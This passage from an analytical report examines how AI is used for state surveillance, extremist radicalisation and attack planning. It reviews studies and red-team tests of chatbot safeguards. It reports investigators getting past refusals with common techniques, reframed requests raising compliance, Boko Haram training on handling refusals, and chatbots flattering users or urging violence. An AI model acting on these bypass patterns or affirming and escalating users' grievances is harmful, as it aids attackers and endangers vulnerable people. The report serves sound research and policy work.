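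Audience size is a poor measure when the aim is to frighten or silence one person. The Chinese operators said they had spread a fake obituary of a living dissident and filed thousands of false complaints to get another man's X account restricted. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted the account, but not the reason, and found impostors using his name. The operators also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up altogether. If that is true, the campaign achieved its purpose even though few people saw it.

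### Surveillance of dissidents

Before a state can harass its critics, it has to find out who they are, whom they talk to and what might put pressure on them. AI is good at this work, which requires a great deal of reading, much of it in foreign languages.

Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its files record scandals and other possible sources of leverage over Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Presbyterians and members of the banned Falun Gong movement. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. At ten seconds a tweet, one person would have needed about 430 hours just to read them.

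AI can also replace a translator. An operator who worked in Chinese and spoke no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur fighters there. The model wrote messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised on how to continue. The operator also used it to build profiles from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, noting people who were short of money or had relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Chinese security services can threaten those relatives, which a private individual with the same profiles could not do.

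In other cases, people used AI to build the surveillance system itself. A consultant working for Mali's intelligence service relied mainly on Claude to engineer a platform that covers all three national mobile networks, with roughly 25 million SIM cards. It collects calls and text messages and produces a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. The finished platform uses AI models on the service's own computers, so it kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant.

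Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) concludes that AI lowers the barriers for governments that want to spy on dissidents. It does so mostly by reducing the cost of skilled labour. Mali's government already had police who could act on a dossier and power over the phone companies, but it lacked a large team of programmers. One consultant with a Claude subscription could partly replace that team. Commercial vendors can spread the same help to other governments. A user whom Anthropic linked to the surveillance company S2T was sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf into groups such as "clerical", "military" and "youth", though Anthropic banned the account while the work was still a pilot.

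Anthropic could not link most of these files to an arrest or an interrogation. But the saving in labour is easier to establish than a change in political opinion, because security services have long paid people to do the same work. The saving lets them watch people who were previously not worth an analyst's time. One Chinese user, apparently a police academy student, used Claude to help write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for questioning or closely monitoring their movements.

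The system linked to S2T prompted Claude to guess people's political leanings from their posts and to attach a confidence score to each guess. Mistakes may do little to discourage this use. Unlike a fraudster, who loses the money after misjudging a victim, a security service may never find out that it has misjudged a citizen, and the citizen suffers for the mistake.

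## Can AI radicalise people or help those who try to?

Unlike a political campaign, which has to sway many people slightly, an extremist movement can do serious damage by radicalising only a handful. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) defines radicalisation as a process in which people adopt extremist ideologies or conspiracy theories, tie their identity to those beliefs and, in some cases, come to support violence. Many people go only partway through this process and never harm anyone.

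AI could contribute to radicalisation in three ways. Extremists can use it to write, illustrate and translate propaganda. They can build or adapt a chatbot that recruits for them. An ordinary chatbot can also keep affirming a user's grievance with no recruiter involved. The first two are uplift in the strict sense, because AI helps someone who is already a malicious actor. A chatbot that affirms a grievance matters because it may turn the user into one.

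### Extremist propaganda

Extremists of several kinds already make propaganda with AI. James Stevenson, writing for CREST, a British security research centre, describes an Islamic State outlet that uses AI-generated news presenters to deliver bulletins in several languages, in the style of CNN or Al Jazeera. He also reports that within three hours of the murders in Southport, England, on 29 July 2024, an anti-immigration account on X had posted an AI-generated image of men with knives, in traditional Muslim dress, next to a crying child. The image drew about 900,000 views. Other people used a music generator to make xenophobic songs, and a new TikTok account's AI-made protest posters reached 57,000 views, apparently with help from bots.

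As with state propaganda, view counts don't show whether a picture changed anyone's mind or brought anyone onto the street. Jonathan Hall (2025), the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, also points out in his annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, that extremely persuasive terrorist propaganda already exists. His example is far-right imagery that presents past attackers as saints. A new AI-made poster has to compete with this older material, which sympathisers can share for free. AI more clearly helps by saving labour, because a small group can now produce video and translations that used to need a team.

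Audiences may also react badly to material that looks machine-made. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* reports Hall's suggestion that "reams of spam-like propaganda may prove a turn-off". He expects al-Qaeda to be cautious, because its followers value authentic messages from senior leaders, and far-right forums to be keener, because their users enjoy "creative nastiness" and care less about who made it.

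The experiments on this point used ordinary rather than extremist material, and their results differ. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title. It cites a 2023 study by Altay and Gilardi, in which readers distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Both results can be right, since people may distrust a source and still find its argument convincing. Neither experiment covers Hall's case, in which a follower wants to hear from a particular leader and gets a bot.

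### Chatbots built to spread hatred

The clearest example of a purpose-built extremist chatbot is Arya, from the social network Gab, which many far-right extremists use. Dukić and his colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, gave Arya and nine mainstream systems the same opening prompts. They rated 162 of Arya's 180 replies as high-risk. About three-quarters actively encouraged or escalated the user's views, often by adding extremist themes that the prompt had not mentioned. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that, in a conversation about crime by migrants, Arya told the user to "arm your household now" and to form a patrol of trusted white men.

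Hateful chatbots are easy to find, but evidence that one has recruited anybody is much harder to find. People who open Arya probably came to Gab first, so many of them may already share its views.

Hall has looked for chatbots that promote terrorism. In January 2024, LBC's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* reported that he had posed as an ordinary user on Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. One of them "did not stint in its glorification of Islamic State", according to TechInformed's *UK terrorism tsar calls for laws to tackle AI chatbot radicalisation*. In his 2025 report, Hall wrote that he knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation, but a bot can glorify terrorism without its maker wanting recruits. He has said that some bots of this kind are "presented as fun and satirical models", according to the John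 O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*. Large companies' chatbots can also produce hateful output by accident. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X, where far more people could see them than would ever visit Gab.

A recruiter may not need to build anything, because some leading models will argue for harmful positions on request. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models would do this on topics including radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without being tricked into it. The tests, from February 2026, measured only the models' willingness, not how well their arguments would work on a real person.

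Hall argues that someone who built a chatbot to radicalise lonely people would probably commit no terrorism offence under British law. Urging a chatbot to commit terrorism is not a crime, because a chatbot isn't a person. A user who talks to one privately publishes nothing to anybody else, so the user commits no propaganda offence either, and the builder has no offence to assist. The law does apply once a user starts preparing an attack or obtains instructions for one. Hall would prefer a new offence of making a program designed to stir up racial, religious or sexuality-based hatred, modelled on the existing law against hacking tools. He thinks an offence limited to "terrorist chatbots" would be very hard to prove, and a careless definition could catch satirists, or any developer who knows that a few of its millions of users will misuse the product.

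### Ordinary chatbots and private grievances

ISD focused mainly on mainstream chatbots. Its earlier research had found that one-to-one contact matters more in radicalisation than broad exposure to extremist material, and a chatbot offers one-to-one contact at any hour, with nobody else there to object. Chatbots also tend towards sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. Dukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations in which the model was ten times as likely to affirm what users said as to criticise it.

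The team covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each, its analysts played a curious user, a committed believer and a believer who wanted to act. Two analysts separately held a ten-prompt conversation with each of the ten systems for every combination of topic and role, which gave 1,800 replies.

| System | Type | Affirmed the user without challenge | Encouraged or escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
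| Nomi | Companion | 48.9% | 5% or less |
| Replika | Companion | 42.5% | 5% or less |
| Character.AI | Companion | 20.6% | 5% or less |
| Gemini 3 | General-purpose | 23.9% | 5% or less |
| Meta AI | General-purpose | 19.4% | None |
| ChatGPT, Claude | General-purpose | 3.3–7.2% | None |
| DeepSeek, Grok | General-purpose | 3.3–7.2% | 5% or less |
| Arya | Gab's chatbot | 16% | 75.6% |

Mainstream systems challenged the user more often than not. About one reply in thirty was high-risk, and most of the worst replies endorsed a conspiracy theory rather than calling for violence. The published counts of escalating replies from mainstream systems differ (48 in one passage, 25 in a breakdown by ideology), but the overall totals fit the lower number.

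The systems' replies became riskier as conversations went on, with the average for mainstream systems rising from 1.6 to 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 2 still means low risk, so the typical conversation ended without much harm, but the systems didn't become more careful as users moved closer to acting. Nomi began one conversation by defending feminism but stopped after ten exchanges. Only Claude consistently calmed conversations down.

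The finding that companion chatbots are riskier doesn't isolate the effect of the product, because ISD had to give each companion a personality and chose traits such as "judgement-free", "edgy" and "loyal". Those traits more or less amount to an instruction to agree, which the general-purpose chatbots weren't given. People do set up companions like this, so the result is realistic for them.

Character.AI also did badly in a separate test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the chatbot actively encouraged violence in seven cases, including by suggesting beating up a US senator. The testers in both studies were playing a role, so neither study could show whether chatbots radicalise real users.

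### Attackers who confided in chatbots

The best-known real case is still Jaswant Singh Chail, the Windsor Castle intruder of 2021. He came to believe that his "girlfriend", a character on Replika, was an angelic being guiding his destiny. Dukić and colleagues think that her constant affirmation helped turn a private fantasy into a conviction that killing the Queen was morally right, although the chatbot never explicitly advocated terrorism. Hall calls the case only "terrorism-adjacent". The case fits the definition of radicalisation awkwardly because Chail's beliefs owed so much to delusion.

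The same is true of later cases that ISD cites. In one, ChatGPT allegedly reinforced the paranoia of a Connecticut man who then became violent. In another, a lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini led a user to consider a mass-casualty attack. If these accounts are accurate, people losing touch with reality are at least as much at risk as people drifting towards an ideology, and a safeguard that looks for extremist slogans would miss the first group.

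A school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 is closer to ideological violence, and it resembled other attacks by violent misogynists. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the 16-year-old attacker spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three female classmates. Months of editing a manifesto with a chatbot could harden a person's views, but this attacker may have held them firmly from the start and wanted only to improve the writing.

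### A benchmark for conversations about violence

Most terrorism-related tests of AI models measure whether a model will help with propaganda, weapons or planning. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, wanted to test what happens earlier, while a person's motive is still forming. It worked with Digital Public Square on a benchmark now called Elevate.

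Windeler and Rice describe the method in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* Researchers first write opening messages that a vulnerable person might send, based on open-source research into real extremists. A panel that includes members who have worked directly with people leaving violent movements checks that the messages are realistic. An AI system then plays the user in a multi-turn conversation with the chatbot. Finally, human and AI judges score the whole conversation against a rubric, and the team checks the other scores against the experts' scores.

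The foundation has tested 11 chatbots this way. Mackenzie Rice of the foundation described two kinds of scenario in an interview for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026). In one, the user wants information, and the chatbot should notice when a full answer would be dangerous. In the other, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot must avoid escalating it. Refusing may be the right response to a dangerous question, but it is a poor way to handle an angry and lonely person, who can move to a chatbot that agrees with him.

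Judges often disagreed about where harm begins, so a chatbot fails a scenario when a majority of them fail it. That rule is reasonable for such a vague boundary, but a pass or fail doesn't show how close the vote was. A chatbot would fail whether three of five judges objected to its reply or all five did. Rice does not think her team got the boundaries perfect at the first attempt. VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026) announced that the foundation has also released a joint report, which argues for AI safety tests designed around specific threats.

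The usefulness of any such benchmark depends on whether it tests the product people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used 56 conversations of twenty turns each to measure whether ChatGPT encourages conspiratorial thinking. It ran some through the ordinary chat interface and others through the API, the interface developers use to build on the model. Researchers almost always test only the API, which users almost never see.

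### Talking people out of it

Chatbots can also weaken extreme beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect was still there two months later.

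This matters for radicalisation because conspiracy theories often connect a vague grievance to an extremist ideology that explains it. A person who doubts the conspiracy has less reason to accept the ideology. A chatbot can also answer the exact claim that a believer finds convincing, which a leaflet can't do. A chatbot with the opposite instructions could use the same detailed knowledge to strengthen a belief, which is why Kowal and colleagues' results on willingness are relevant.

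But the volunteers in that experiment had agreed to discuss their beliefs, and most people who believe conspiracy theories will not turn to violence. Facts may also change behaviour less than they change opinion. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, supplying facts changed people's minds more than any other approach but was the least effective at getting them to act. Chail seems to have wanted company and a sense of destiny more than an explanation of the facts. ISD suggests using chatbots for modest tasks, such as calming a conversation or pointing the user to help, with trained people involved and independent evaluation.

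### Was the threat "purely theoretical"?

In setting out the case against new laws, Hall argued that there was no basis for changing legislation to deal with "purely theoretical use cases". He added that the absence of AI-enabled attacks might suggest that the whole issue was overblown. Press coverage in July 2025 applied "purely theoretical" more broadly, as his verdict on terrorist use of generative AI. Elsewhere in his report, Hall wrote that terrorists will exploit the technology, and he called chatbot radicalisation the most difficult problem.

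On attack planning, his report was out of date before he published it, because it reviewed 2023. By July 2025 there had been the Pirkkala stabbing and two explosions in the United States, in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, whose perpetrators had consulted chatbots. The count has grown since then. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) lists more than 30 public cases, linked to over 70 deaths, and calls such use "no longer hypothetical".

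On radicalisation, Hall's caution has held up better. Those tallies count people who used AI as an operational aid, and most of them presumably had a motive before they asked for help, so the tallies do not show that a chatbot supplied it. AI-made propaganda exists, but its effect is unproven. Recruiting bots remain mostly theoretical, at least in public evidence. The evidence on chatbots that affirm a user's views comes from a few disturbing cases and a good deal of testing without real users.

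### Why cause is so hard to show

Usually only the user and the provider can see chatbot conversations, and investigators may get them only after an attack. Even a full record may not establish the motive. Hall describes the case of the man who attacked Liverpool Women's Hospital in 2021. No chatbot was involved, yet police spent two years on the case before concluding that he was most likely aggrieved about his asylum claim.

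The path to violence can also take years and involve many influences. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) describes a year of lone attackers, online inspiration, conspiracy theories and personal grievances, with terrorism shading into violence for its own sake. A chatbot may be one of dozens of influences, or the only one that a lonely person still listens to, and the chat logs look much the same in both cases.

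The fact that an attacker used a chatbot doesn't prove much either. If half the young men in a country use chatbots, about half of its young male attackers will have chat histories, even if chatbots have no effect. Researchers would have to compare attackers with similar people who had the same grievances and used the same chatbots but hurt nobody, and those people rarely come to anyone's attention.

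Researchers can't run a trial, partly for ethical reasons and partly because it would need too many participants. Suppose one in a million people with a grievance would commit an attack in a given year, and a sycophantic chatbot doubled that risk. Researchers would need about 24 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Yet in a country with 10 million people with a grievance, the same doubling would mean ten more attacks a year.

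## Can AI help someone plan a violent attack?

Someone planning a violent attack has to choose a target, get a weapon, learn to use it and avoid arrest before the attack. How much knowledge this takes depends on the weapon. Building a bomb requires skills that most people lack, so a chatbot's advice can make more difference to a bomber than to someone with a knife, who needs to know very little.

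*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, analyses two ways future AI could make bomb plots more dangerous. AI could give plotters better technical help than they can get elsewhere, or it could make them harder to detect, whether by advising them on how to avoid arrest or by reducing their need to contact other people. A plotter who looks for a mentor in an extremist forum may find an undercover police officer. Asking a chatbot avoids that risk, although the provider of a closed model may have a record of the conversation.

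### Inside Boko Haram

Most public evidence about terrorists and AI comes from what they post online, so it mainly concerns propaganda. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, instead held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. The interviewees came from both of its rival factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes her study.

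Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but she says in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that persuading people to talk still took a lot of trust building. She held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, according to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). Her interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. Much of what they described therefore involved models about two years older than today's.

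Former members said the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Before an attack, they asked for help identifying captured equipment, repairing weapons and improving explosives, and for advice on tactics and keeping their activities secret. Some described asking for advice during an operation, and afterwards they used AI to work out what had gone wrong. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* also includes less obviously violent questions, such as those about modifying motorcycles.

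Both factions set up specialist units for this work. The units asked the models questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and managed paid subscriptions on several platforms. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves and had to pass their questions to a commander or unit member. Juelich told the news agency AFP that the factions had "really institutionalised it", so its use wasn't limited to a few curious commanders. A faction organised this way can keep using AI after any one member dies or leaves.

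Foreign jihadists helped build these units. Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described repeated training visits between 2023 and 2025, one of which brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and taught commanders how to use the models, including how to deal with refusals. Members of the other faction said different jihadist contacts had trained them. The models refused some requests, but interviewees described this as manageable. Juelich did not test whether the same people would get past current safeguards.

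This is good evidence of adoption. Former members of the two rival factions, which had separate trainers, described similar arrangements, and that would be unlikely if a few people were exaggerating. It also counts against the expectation that jihadist groups would adopt AI slowly and use it mostly for propaganda. Glazzard and colleagues expected terrorists to prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and a chatbot subscription fits that description well enough.

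It is harder to tell whether AI made the factions' attacks more effective. Former members said it did, and several credited it with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. One recalled an operation in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. But they could have reached much the same conclusion from the losses alone.

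It is also hard to tell whether AI improved the explosives. Juelich found that knowledge of AI spread between jihadist groups through the same channels that have long spread weapons skills and battlefield tactics. If a faction's bombs improved after foreign trainers arrived, the cause might have been a chatbot, the trainers or ordinary practice. An interviewee who saw all three at once may not have been able to tell which was responsible.

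Retrospective testimony has other weaknesses. People were describing events from a year or more earlier, and those who leave an armed group may differ from those who stay. Because the factions restricted access to AI, an ordinary fighter's account of what it contributed may be second-hand. An interview can't recover the model's answer or show that it was correct. As HSToday notes, the study does not measure how much AI improved the factions' capabilities or claim that AI enabled any attack that could not otherwise have happened.

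Boko Haram was well placed to benefit from chatbots because it already had fighters, weapons and territory. It also attacked often enough to try out advice and abandon what failed. Most people who plot alone lack these resources and usually get only one attempt.

### Plots in Europe and North America

For three or four years, groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda used AI mainly to make propaganda. DW reports that researchers then saw a notable rise in its use for planning during 2025. An analysis in Small Wars Journal (2025), based on a database of that year's plots and attacks, found that the people behind them had used AI to learn about subjects ranging from secrecy to weapons, to create pictures of the attacks they intended, and to refine their plans by conversing with it.

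ICCT concentrated on operational use in Europe and North America, leaving out people who had only made or shared propaganda. It counted "at least eleven" "terrorist and extremist plots" since the beginning of 2025, but also says it analysed twelve "violent plots" that chatbots supported. These figures are compatible because the first is a minimum, and the extra plot may also fall just outside the first count's period, region or definition. Either way, the total is about a dozen in nearly two years.

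ICCT's twelve plots are a small share of known terrorism. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that Europol, the EU police agency, counted 45 attacks in EU countries in 2025, including those that failed or that police stopped. At that rate, the EU alone would have had about 80 in the 22 months that ICCT covers. The twelve plots would be about 15 percent of that total even if all of them had been in the EU, and some were in North America.

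The comparison is rough because ICCT and Europol count slightly different things. The true share is probably higher, since chatbots are now so widely used that many plotters must have consulted one without anyone noticing or making it public. A count like ICCT's can confirm that AI-assisted plots exist but not how common they are.

It also doesn't show what the AI contributed. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager they suspected of planning a school attack. They alleged he had used AI "in the potential planning", which could mean anything from asking it for a detailed schedule to asking a few questions that a search engine would have answered just as well.

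AI does not seem to have been essential to some attacks. The Pirkkala school attacker consulted a chatbot for months, but he used a knife, and nothing about the attack seems to have required expert knowledge. Cook reports that he wrote of wanting to do something "significant" and "exciting". The chatbot may have affected his motive, but it probably did not give him an ability he lacked.

Bombings are more plausible cases of uplift. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a Tech Against Terrorism finding that a group aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The chatbot could have filled a gap in the group's knowledge, but so could other members or older manuals. The timing of the research doesn't establish which source mattered.

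Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker is broader than ICCT's dataset because it covers mass violence without a political motive as well as terrorism. According to the organization's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), at least 11 AI tools served as an "operational assistant" in the tracker's more than 30 public cases. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, but as the New Delhi case shows, that total counts deaths in attacks where someone used AI, whether or not AI made a difference.

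The tracker is still useful because it shows that plotters have turned to at least 11 tools. If one company tightened its safeguards, plotters would have plenty of alternatives.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) says that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with Anthropic's model, a case from the company's September 2026 threat report. Their attempt is evidence that people with military aims will try a commercial chatbot, but it is not evidence of uplift, at least for missiles, which require parts, machinery and testing as well as advice.

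A model probably changed the outcome if a plotter had been stuck on a step, asked the model about it, received advice that worked and then got further than before. Some of the Boko Haram accounts describe this sequence, though they rely on memory. Much less is publicly known about most plots in Europe and North America. Chat logs could show whether the same sequence occurred, but they usually reach a court long after the arrest is reported.

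Like other incident records, these omit plotters whose AI use never came to light, so they miss some of the harm that AI does. They also omit people who gave up after a refusal, which is some of the harm that safeguards prevent.

### What testers obtained from chatbots

Several organizations have tested what the models will provide. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, described its covert tests in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tech Against Terrorism has run a benchmark twice, first as a pilot and then on a much larger set of models, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested ten chatbots with CNN, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026).

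All four exercises produced alarming headlines, but they measured different things.

| Test | What the testers did | What counted against the model | Comparison with life without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, spring 2026 | Pursued one attack scenario on each of four platforms, continuing after refusals | A plan that a person would probably be able to carry out | A statement that the work would otherwise take weeks or months |
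| Tech Against Terrorism, pilot | Put nearly 2,500 single questions to 27 models | An answer that gave usable help | What a web search easily finds |
| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | Put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models | Even a single full and specific answer on a mass-casualty topic, or an overall score under 90 out of 100 | None in the one-answer rule |
| CCDH and CNN | Questioned ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys | Assistance with an imaginary attack | None |

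### GAO's covert tests

GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, randomly assigning two to a scenario about an attack meant to cause mass casualties and two to one meant to cause economic damage. All four produced a plan in less than 12 hours, including suggestions about where, when and how to attack. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing material or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with techniques that were already common.

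The investigators then checked the plans through their own research, surveillance and interviews with specialists, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. They concluded that the plans were viable, meaning that a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*). Two of the platforms also suggested ways to avoid attracting police attention. In the terms used in *AI and Bomb Plots*, they offered help with both technical skill and avoiding detection.

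GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. The platforms added speed by combining scattered material into a plan within hours. But GAO did not have anyone prepare the same plans with a search engine, so its figure of "weeks or months" without AI is an estimate. GAO also says the 12 hours could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

It is debatable whether the time saved matters. Someone planning a single attack may not be in a hurry, but a shorter plot gives the police, relatives and friends less time to notice it. Suppose a plot takes 12 weeks, eight of them spent on research, and each week carries a 5 percent chance of discovery. The plotter has a 54 percent chance of remaining undetected (0.95^12). If AI removes the eight weeks of research, the chance rises to 81 percent (0.95^4). The real gain is probably smaller, because reading at home attracts less notice than buying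 equipment, but a shorter plot also leaves the plotter less time to reconsider.

GAO ran one test on each platform, and Kevin Walsh, its director of IT and cybersecurity, said this was not a statistically significant sample. Even if all four platforms were equally easy to misuse, four successes in four attempts would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 40 percent. One success on each platform is still enough to show that each can be misused.

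The plans also contained mistakes, including a map from one platform with roads in the wrong places. GAO did not test every step. A novice could easily spot a wrong road on arrival but may be unable to recognise a technical error before it ruins the attempt.

OpenAI and Google objected that GAO had tested earlier versions of their models, and all four companies said they had since made improvements. Anthropic did not dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from its system. These replies do not contradict GAO's result for spring 2026, and nobody has published a repeat of the tests on the newer versions.

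Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, said that unless Congress acted, it was "a question of when—not if" somebody would use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. GAO was more restrained, calling misuse "a growing risk" and making no recommendations.

### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

GAO's investigators kept going until they had a plan, whereas Tech Against Terrorism's pilot gave each model one chance to answer each question, with no follow-ups, retries after a refusal or tricks to bypass safeguards. Of the nearly 2,500 responses, 57 percent were full refusals. Another 15 percent were what the organisation calls hedged compliance, in which the model began by refusing but then supplied the material. A simple count could easily mistake these for refusals.

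In the pilot, about a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what is easy to find on the web. This figure is for responses, although ICCT describes it as a third of the models. Those responses could come from many models that each help occasionally, or from a few that help nearly every time.

The sample included two models whose safeguards other developers had removed, and these models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, these two supplied about 7 percent of the responses and added at most 7 percentage points to the overall compliance rate. The other 25 models would still have complied with about 28 percent or more of requests, so the headline result does not depend on the two modified models.

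The average result depends on which models Tech Against Terrorism chose. Twenty-three of the 27 were open-weight, including some small ones, but most people use a handful of closed chatbots, so the average is not the chance that a typical user would get help. Results differed widely between models, and Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The organisation found that whether a model was open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones, as long as the safeguards were still in place.

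Models refused around 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. One explanation is that developers have trained their models hardest on the dangers that first come to mind. This is a serious gap, because an attacker who can't get help with a bomb may choose something simpler. Changing the stated purpose of a request while keeping its technical content the same also raised compliance from 17 percent to 42 percent.

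The pilot has the best baseline of the four exercises. Tech Against Terrorism used software to run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, and graded the difference between that and the AI's answers. This addresses the objection that the information is public. But someone with poor research skills may find much less than a competent searcher, so the method could understate how much AI would help them.

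Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. The questions were in English and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. That is a fair description of what the models would provide, since a persistent user could presumably get more from most of them. But the pilot has no data on how many people would ask such questions or what they would manage to do with the answers, so its results can't be read as a minimum estimate of harm.

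In October, three in five of more than 130 models failed the larger test. This figure can't be compared with the pilot's one-third, because it counts models and the pilot's counts responses. The October rule is also strict. A model fails if it gives a single complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, however many other requests it refuses.

The effect of such a rule depends heavily on the number of questions. If a model answers one in 500 dangerous requests and refuses the rest, a test of 300 requests has about a 45 percent chance of producing at least one bad answer, which is enough to fail the model. For a model that answers one in 200, the chance is 78 percent. A strict rule makes sense when one answer that helps an attacker could contribute to many deaths, especially since a determined user can also ask 300 questions. But a failing result doesn't show whether the model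 answers dangerous requests often or only rarely.

The share of models that fail also counts every model equally, whether it has few users or hundreds of millions. That makes it a poor estimate of how often the public gets dangerous answers, but it clearly shows that someone willing to try several models will find one that helps.

### Testers posing as 13-year-olds

For the CCDH and CNN test, researchers pretended to be boys of 13, some American and some Irish, and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks, from school shootings to bombings. Eight of the ten assisted in more than half of their responses, with advice on places to attack and weapons to use.

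The chosen age was realistic. According to Cook, about a third of the 486 people European police arrested on suspicion of terrorism in 2025 were under 18, and most of those were boys. The age should also have made refusal easier, since there are very few good reasons for a chatbot to discuss weapons and targets with a child who seems to be planning an attack.

However, this exercise is the weakest of the four as a measure of uplift. It counts an answer as help even when the same information is on an ordinary map or a shop's website. A boy who asks where crowds gather learns little he didn't know. The test does show that most of the chatbots did not reliably treat the conversation as dangerous. A chatbot's failure to object may matter to a 13-year-old even if the information it gives is worthless.

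### Why a viable plan is not an attack

An expert who judges a written plan viable may fill small gaps without noticing, because the missing steps seem obvious to a professional. A novice has to follow the same plan without that experience. People often get less out of a model than it can do on its own. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices using models scored well below the models alone on one of the tests.

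Attacks also fail for reasons that have little to do with the plan. According to Europol, about half of the 45 attacks in the EU in 2025 failed or were foiled. None was a major mass-casualty incident, and six people died across all of them. Even a well-informed attacker may have trouble getting the weapon, may attract attention or may lose his nerve.

A simple model shows how much a better plan could contribute:

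chance of a successful attack = (sound plan) × (working weapon) × (no detection) × (going through with it)

Suppose each of these has a 50 percent chance. The attack then succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If AI guarantees a sound plan and changes nothing else, the chance doubles to 12.5 percent. That is a large increase in danger, but seven in eight people with a sound plan would still fail. GAO's result is consistent with both the increased danger and the high failure rate.

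AI may also affect the other steps. If the model's advice also raises the chance of avoiding detection from 50 to 75 percent, the overall chance reaches almost 19 percent, three times the original. AI could help someone who lacks only knowledge much more than someone who also lacks money, materials and resolve. That is one reason to expect a larger effect on an organisation such as Boko Haram, which already has most of what an attack requires.

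Better plans could occasionally make attacks less likely to succeed. Many attackers use knives or vehicles because they are easy to get and use. If a chatbot persuades one of them that he can manage something more ambitious, he may spend months on a project that makes him easier for the police to catch and then fails. The four exercises could not detect this effect because they ended once the model had answered.

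## Does AI bring chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within reach?

AI developers worry about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons because a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Successful attacks have been rare. An attacker usually has to make the weapon or obtain material that governments guard, and information is only part of what either requires.

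### Why a correct plan is not enough

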